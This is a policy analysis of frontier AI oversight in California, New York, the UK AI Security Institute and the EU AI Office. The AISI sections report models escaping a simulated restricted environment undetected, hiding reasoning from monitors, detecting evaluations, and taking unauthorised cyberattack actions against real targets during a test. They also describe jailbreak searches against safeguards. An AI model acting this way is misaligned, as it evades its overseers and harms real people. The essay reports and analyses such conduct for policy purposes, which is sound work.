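In 2026, Newsom signed two California laws that support outside checks on AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to use these assessors or auditors, since Newsom's office presented mandatory outside oversight as a new recommendation when it announced plans for stricter rules that November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting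 even stronger* (2026).

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order opposing state AI laws in general, according to the National Law Review. The order can direct federal agencies, including the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, but it can't overturn a state law. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that.

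The main attempt in Congress to override state AI laws is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, frontier developers would be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates opposed it.

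In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports their argument that developers need "clear rules of the road" rather than a patchwork of state regulations. Some Democrats also prefer federal regulation. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still did.

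There are good reasons for a national rule. A model trained in one state is used everywhere, and a federal body could combine company reports with classified intelligence that a state emergency office will not have. It could also hire more people than New York has. The audits in the June draft would go further than anything SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act requires.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is less convincing for frontier models than for AI in general. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027. New York rewrote its act to match California's. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that New York's office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports. A company that has written a framework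 for one of these two states has done most of the work needed to comply in the other. A patchwork could develop if California adopts stricter testing rules and other states don't follow.

Supporters of the state laws mainly object to losing them before anything better exists. Three years is a long time in this field, and a weak federal law would be hard to replace once it had displaced the state laws. Some also oppose making SB 53 the national rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California can tolerate an imperfect law because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update it. Congress is much slower, so the group wants any federal law to let agencies set binding standards.

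California has accepted the argument for a single rule within its own borders. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025. Unlike Congress so far, California replaced the rules it overrode with a law of its own. The June draft had still not been formally introduced in Congress in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and bills that haven't passed will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

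## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, some of them before release and with safeguards switched off, but no British law requires companies to provide them. California and New York, by contrast, can require AI companies to write reports but can't test their models.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. Its first remit was to help Britain build and adopt large AI models as well as make them safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and focused it on studying the risks. By his account, its parent department then employed one full-time researcher in frontier AI. In September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

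In November 2023, around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained chair. The government wanted the new institute to keep sudden advances in AI from surprising Britain and the world. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Both are research missions that don't include approving models or policing companies.

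Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute's priorities changed somewhat, but its powers stayed the same, and its research changed less than one might expect. It still studies whether models deceive their overseers, and its researchers wrote in December 2026 that "alignment is not solved".

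AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It pays less than AI companies do, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government. Its current directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November.

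### No law behind it

AISI is part of a ministry, so its directors answer to ministers and it has no legal independence. It is less clear which ministry it belongs to. In December 2026 its website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the government seems to have reorganised its departments, since *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office also answered press questions about the institute in September.

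The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November 2026 that AISI is not a regulator and that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). According to the committee, voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

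The UK has no law on frontier AI that would stop a company from releasing a model AISI considers dangerous. If AISI tested a model and concluded that it could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, it could explain its findings to the company and warn ministers, but a company that thought its safeguards were good enough could still release the model.

The governing Labour Party promised to change this. Its 2024 manifesto called for binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim without announcing a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Two years later, no such bill seems to have reached Parliament.

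The government has recently talked more about standards than legislation. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains AISI's part in this work. It acknowledges that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI wants to help the industry agree on best practice, which could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

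Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, has proposed going further with an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The bill would ban work on superintelligent AI in Britain and oblige the government to track and limit systems that might lead to it, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. That would give the government a real mandate to monitor AI development, but few private member's bills become law without government support.

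The Commons committee lists ten gaps in the current framework, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and weak control over training, containment and internal use. Others concern incident reporting, the power to stop a deployment, and protection for whistleblowers. The government normally answers a committee's report within two months, so a reply is due around mid-January 2027.

Even a good law would have limited reach. The committee notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would be much harder to regulate a model that a company uses only in its San Francisco office.

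### How the institute gets its models

AISI negotiates access with each company. The terms do not seem to be public, although AISI has announced a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. Outsiders therefore have to infer what the agreements allow from what AISI has tested.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually works on AI systems shortly before their release. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment and that companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, and with defence scientists.

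The institute also gets model versions that are not released to the public. It disables some safety filters in its own cyber tests, for the same reason that its American partner, CAISI, tests models with reduced safeguards.

AISI sometimes receives several versions of one model. In May 2026, a month after Mythos first appeared, it tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). According to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the checkpoint completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Testing only the April version would have understated the capabilities Anthropic had by May, which is a good argument for testing more than once.

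These checkpoints seem to come from late in development. There is no public evidence that AISI has examined a model midway through its main training run or received a company's training plans.

AISI has no right to see logs of how AI companies use their models internally. As a partial substitute, it simulates the work a model might do inside a company and watches how the model behaves. Working with Anthropic, AISI used this method on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research they had been asked to help with. This is closer to internal use than most government testing gets, although AISI designs the simulated company itself.

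It is also unclear whether AISI can publish without a company's consent. It has published unflattering results about named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But in December 2026 it reported results for the newest model it had tested, codenamed DERWENT, without revealing who made it. This suggests companies can keep at least some facts from being published, and shows that AISI tests some models before the public can identify them.

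### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's broadest public work, brings together its evaluations since November 2023 in fields such as cyber, chemistry and biology. The finding on safeguards is the most useful for judging the institute. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, and record how long the search takes. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

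AISI probably deserves a little of the credit, because it reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies. But the testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Several hours is also not long for a determined attacker, and protection still varied between companies. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so officials have to decide how many hours safeguards should hold.

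AISI has also found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly match the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 covered five domains and compared Chinese models with American ones, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The shrinking gap is a problem for AISI, which tests closed models before release, because the capabilities it finds in them may be available in models anyone can download about six months later.

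The most important recent work is AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, and often the reasoning text that model writes as it plans, and flags anything that looks wrong. "Monitorability" is the extent to which such a monitor can detect a system doing something undesirable.

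In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) predicted that this kind of oversight would erode, based partly on 25 interviews with experts from companies, government, academia and campaign groups. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

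One experiment measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing down any working. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't detect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best.

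In another experiment, models were asked to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, about 16 of every 100 runs there would have ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

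In an alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such a test, which is the result most directly relevant to government testing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

If a model behaves well in 96 runs in which it considered whether it was being tested, the testers can't easily tell whether it would behave as well in an ordinary office, though the suspicion may not have affected its behavior. Records of real work inside the company would be better evidence because that work isn't staged, but AISI can only ask for them and has no power to demand them.

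The researchers tested whether models could keep particular thoughts out of their written reasoning by telling them to do so, and the report gives no figure for how often this happens in normal use. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reported that their latest models were harder to monitor than earlier ones, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

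### Nineteen unauthorised actions

In July 2026 the institute had an incident of its own during a cyber evaluation in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had live internet access, as was then normal in AISI's cyber tests, and some of their safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July.

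Some of the agents had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. The institute ran the evaluation 122 times with several models and found unauthorised actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to a passage quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* by the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026). The attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

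The behaviour was concentrated in one model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. All the other models combined did so in one of their 79 runs. A company that tested a different model, or tested Mythos 5 only two or three times, could easily have missed the problem.

AISI then reran the evaluation in simulation to find out why it happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. The researchers conclude that testers should treat bad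 behaviour as serious evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is fake.

AISI handled the aftermath well. Although no law required it to, it published an account on 4 August, a week after noticing the transfers and within the 15 days that California allows companies. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. During the pause, with help from the NCSC, it tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

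The incident complicates the case for giving governments more access. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July and went on for three days, even though the team running the tests is probably the most experienced government testing team in the world. A body with a statutory right to unreleased models with their safeguards removed would need security at least as good as the developer's, and several smaller institutes would struggle to provide it. But the tests also uncovered a serious fault in Mythos 5, and the institute could tell the public about it because it does not sell the model.

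### Access given, delayed and refused

The case for voluntary access is that companies want what AISI offers. Its testers find flaws that a company missed and explain them privately, which is better for the company than having criminals find them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's pre-release evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, and that several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Companies might share less with an institute that could fine them. Under the voluntary arrangement, AISI has received unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which is more access than any American state can demand by law.

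The arrangement failed twice in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, the first time it had bypassed the institute. American organisations got access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the model as having relaxed safeguards and being available only to approved partners. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic.

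On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Politico* reported two days later that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told *Politico* that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House also wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

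The Trump administration reversed the request after 17 days, the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI would keep its pre-release access to models (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). That autumn, AISI received Mythos 5.2 before its release.

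The 17-day hold did limited damage because AISI could still test the public versions of the September models like any other customer. It lost the chance to test them before release, and probably lost access to the versions without safeguards. For a dangerous model, those losses matter more than keeping public access, because attackers can already look for any flaw that AISI finds after release.

Critics of voluntary access say that it fails when it matters most. The case of Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not test, supports this view. Anthropic built the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences and relaxed its safeguards, so testing it should have been among a security institute's highest priorities. But in the same week AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rates as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. AISI does therefore see some of the most dangerous models, but whether it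 sees a particular one depends on circumstances it doesn't control, which is a weakness even when it gets access.

In the late-September case, the companies' own government asked them to stop, and neither is known to have tired of working with the institute. A company that had watched the Commerce Department shut down Mythos and Fable in June had good reason to comply. It is less certain that Washington played a part in the Mythos 5.1 decision, though Anthropic's statement suggests it did. The argument that companies cooperate with AISI because it is useful may well be right, but it doesn't account for pressure from a third party with more leverage.

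A British law would help only partly. If Parliament required companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, Anthropic could tell the White House that it had no choice. But the White House could then use export controls to forbid what Britain demanded, and the company might delay its British launch. The two governments would have to settle the matter, as they eventually did in October without a law. A statute would make more difference in ordinary cases, such as when a company is short of time before a launch or would rather not hear bad news.

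Legislation would make the most difference during development. A company gains a good deal from having experts attack its safeguards before customers do, but much less from letting officials see how its staff use an unfinished model or what went wrong in a recent training run. Companies are therefore unlikely to share that information regularly out of goodwill, so the Commons committee's recommendations on training and internal use would need legislation more than its recommendations on testing would.

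Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from September that AISI should depend less on early access and do more work that doesn't require it, such as helping British firms that test and certify AI, and researching ways to verify what AI systems and agents have done. This would be a sensible precaution against losing access, and Britain might earn money from it, but ministers would not learn from it what the next unreleased model can do.

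## The EU AI Office

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission founded in 2024, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act came into force in August 2024, so the EU already has the kind of law that Britain's Labour Party promised. Through the office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to take it off the European market, and fine a company that refuses. AISI and CAISI have none of these powers, and California's emergency office can only collect reports.

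The AI Act is a product law, so its duties depend on a company supplying a model in the EU. Lawyers disagree about how far those duties apply to what the company does with the model before supplying it.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks.

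The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. It could therefore apply the heavier duties to a small model distilled from a large one, which a compute threshold alone would not cover, but the AI Office would first have to notice the model.

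A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it crosses the threshold at

10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^25) ≈ 0.28

or about 28% of the way through training. If the run starts on 1 April and proceeds at a steady pace for 90 days, the model crosses on 25 April. Two weeks later, on 9 May, the run still has more than seven weeks to go.

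In practice the company should notify the Commission much earlier, because its training plan already determines the total. If it settled the plan on 1 March, its deadline would be 15 March, more than two weeks before training starts. The Act's preamble supports this reading because it notes that large training runs take considerable planning. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, companies should also estimate the total before the main run begins.

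A notification must show that the model meets the threshold, and it tells the AI Office which company to contact. It doesn't have to include safety results or a plan for protecting the weights, both of which President Biden's order covered. But the EU's threshold is ten times lower than Biden's, so the Office should learn about models that companies would not have had to report under his order.

### The code of practice

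The Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its equipment from attack. The Act describes each duty in a sentence or two, so a company reading only that text would not know which tests to run or how often.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life and to write a framework explaining how. The framework sets "trigger points" for lighter evaluations between the full ones. For example, a company might test a checkpoint every time training compute doubles or whenever it gives more employees access.

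Signatories also commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Neither SB 53 nor the Accord contains such a commitment, which would require a company to stop a training run under some conditions. But the company sets the trigger points, runs the tests and decides what is acceptable. The AI Office receives the framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model, but takes no part in the decision to continue.

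The code has firmer rules on reporting incidents. Signatories must tell the office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company. They have ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Unlike California's law, the code requires them to report stolen weights even if the theft hasn't caused a death or injury.

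OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed in 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters most for monitoring. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. (The more than 180 signatories that the Commission announced in August 2026 belong to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

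Refusing to sign the code doesn't free Meta from the Act's duties. Signatories can point to the code to show how they comply, whereas Meta has to explain its own method, and the Commission's guidelines warn that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. But the Commission can't hold Meta to anything in the code that goes beyond the Act. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes the code as having "limited legal effect". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code, which under the original Act could have given that code general validity across the EU.

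### From requests to fines

Companies have had to comply with the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. It has had all four of its main powers since 2 August 2026 and has used one of them.

| Power | Article | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
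|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Requests to more than 30 providers, then further ones to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model, with access to it | 92 | None |
| Require a company to reduce risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None |
| Fine a company | 101 | None |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", a term that seems to come from EU competition law, where a company may decline to answer such a request. Under the AI Act, however,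 the Commission can fine a provider for not answering or for giving a misleading answer.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office's requests covered security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told scientific advisers that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office has therefore already asked about testing as well as finished products, although this does not prove that it has a right to the answers.

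OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's incidents. The companies had voluntarily given the office some documents, but it found them insufficient. By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a trend that AISI documented two weeks later.

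These requests may lead to formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The power to demand documents about an incident is of little use to officials who don't know it happened. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

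Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check a company's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand access to the model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) or other technical means, including source code. Outside experts can do the testing on its behalf.

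The type of access could determine what the testers find. Through a customer's API, they would see the released model with its safeguards on. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include a version without safeguards, though no company has yet had the chance to contest this reading. AISI gets such versions by asking for them. Before demanding access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

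Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores a request can be fined. Before requesting that a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the office can't demand new safeguards on the basis of a worrying letter alone. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

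Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would seriously threaten a company's European sales. It would do less about a model that is dangerous when used internally by its developer, because staff could keep using it after European customers lost access. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a company can just say it has shut down the model and moved to another one.

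Pandit proposes that regulators clarify which safeguards they can require, such as keeping a model off the internet until the company fixes a safety problem. Such an order would do more to address development than a recall would. It would also raise the disputed question of whether the Act applies to testing.

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the 3% ceiling on fines comes to €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The same ceiling applies if a company withholds a document, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model, so it gains little by obstructing an investigation to hide another violation. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

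The AI Office's main weakness so far is its slow pace. More than three months after the first requests, it was still reading the answers, and Anthropic had meanwhile released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A year-long investigation would probably produce findings about models that few people still use, although it could still clarify what companies have to do with future models.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

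The Act gives the AI Office a panel of 60 independent experts, who may send a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk and the Commission has not classified it. An alert must include a contact at the company and the facts and reasons behind the panel's suspicion. The Commission may then use any of its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

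Suppose several panel members find that an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations is as good at hacking as models trained with five times as many. The model is below the threshold, so its developer has not notified the Commission. The panel could send an alert with its test results, and the Commission could designate the model as carrying systemic risk. An alert about a concrete risk would instead give the office a reason to evaluate a model without first exhausting its requests for documents.

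The panel first met in the summer of 2026 and seems to have issued no public alert since. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members met Virkkunen in October and warned that leading companies had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to a Euronews article cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

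The panel would probably struggle to raise an alert about a model that only its developer has used. Its experts can ask the Commission to request information for them, but they would first need some reason to suspect the model. An employee of the developer is more likely to know about a problem. In August, the AI Office opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers, which accepts reports of any possible violation of the Act. Its scope is broader than that of California's protection for staff whose job is to manage critical risks. But an engineer in San Francisco who used the tool would probably have to rely on American law for protection against being fired.

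### Staffing and the simplification law

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. That is about one person for each provider that received a request in August. The unit can hire outside experts and has a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. But a thorough evaluation of one frontier model could occupy much of the team for weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic release several a year.

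The shortage limits what the office can check. In November the Future Society and other campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

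The July 2026 amendments began in 2025 as part of a Commission package to simplify EU digital law. Under their preamble, the Commission is to give the office adequate money and enough permanent technical staff. The same sentence leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged, so it guarantees neither.

The amendments are best known for delaying the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. These rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, or from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although the delay has led some people to think that the EU postponed the whole AI Act.

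The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the office now also supervises AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on their models, when the same corporate group makes both the system and the model, with some exceptions. A new provision, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, lets the office carry out remote or on-site inspections for this purpose. The Act's separate articles on models still provide for access through technical means but don't mention on-site visits. The office could therefore have clearer authority to inspect a company's premises when it is investigating a chatbot than when it is investigating the underlying model.

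### Does the Act cover a model before release?

Companies have a strong argument that the AI Act does not apply to general-purpose models before they are placed on the market. Article 2, reproduced with amendments marked in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". A later paragraph excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

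The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Some of the Act's text supports this reading. The duty to notify can begin before training does, which would be strange if the Act did not cover unreleased models. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would be almost redundant if the exclusion removed everything before release.

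One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duties as covering a model's whole life, but only if the company eventually puts it on the EU market. In the earlier example, a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally until September and then sells it. In September the office could ask how the company assessed the model during training and protected the weights in March, and could fine it if it had done neither. In May, the office would have much more trouble compelling an answer. Scannell's side could object even to the September questions, since a later sale doesn't obviously undo the exemption that testing had in March. But according to the preamble, the exclusion does not affect the duty to comply once a model reaches the market, and a company can hardly meet a duty to assess development risks if it starts after development.

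This reading would still leave out a model that the company never sells in the EU. Whether the Act applies to such a model depends largely on what the company does with it.

The exclusion for research doesn't obviously apply to a model that a company uses internally for ordinary work, such as answering customers' emails or writing billing software. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screens European users' messages for abuse would probably count.

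Writing code for the company's products is a harder case. A company could argue that the model is only a convenience and its engineers could manage without it. That was a good argument when AI wrote a small share of the code, but it weakens as that share grows. There is a better argument for exempting a model that designs experiments and trains its successor, because that work is plainly research and development. The exemption is therefore strongest for the internal use that worries many researchers most.

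However, after exempting purely internal processes, the Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read literally, this would cover every frontier model, sold or not. But a preamble helps courts interpret a law and can't override its articles, and a company would argue that no obligation is "relevant" to a model outside the Act's scope.

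The office could reach many internal models through a less ambitious argument. The guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a company sells a version with safeguards while its researchers use a helpful-only version from the same run, both arguably belong to a model that is already on the market, and the office could ask about either. The argument doesn't cover the next generation, which comes from a new run and is usually more capable.

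The Commission has also suggested that the Act could cover accidents. An anonymous official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a reason for a regulator to care, but the Act refers to placing a model on the market, which normally means supplying it in the course of business. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

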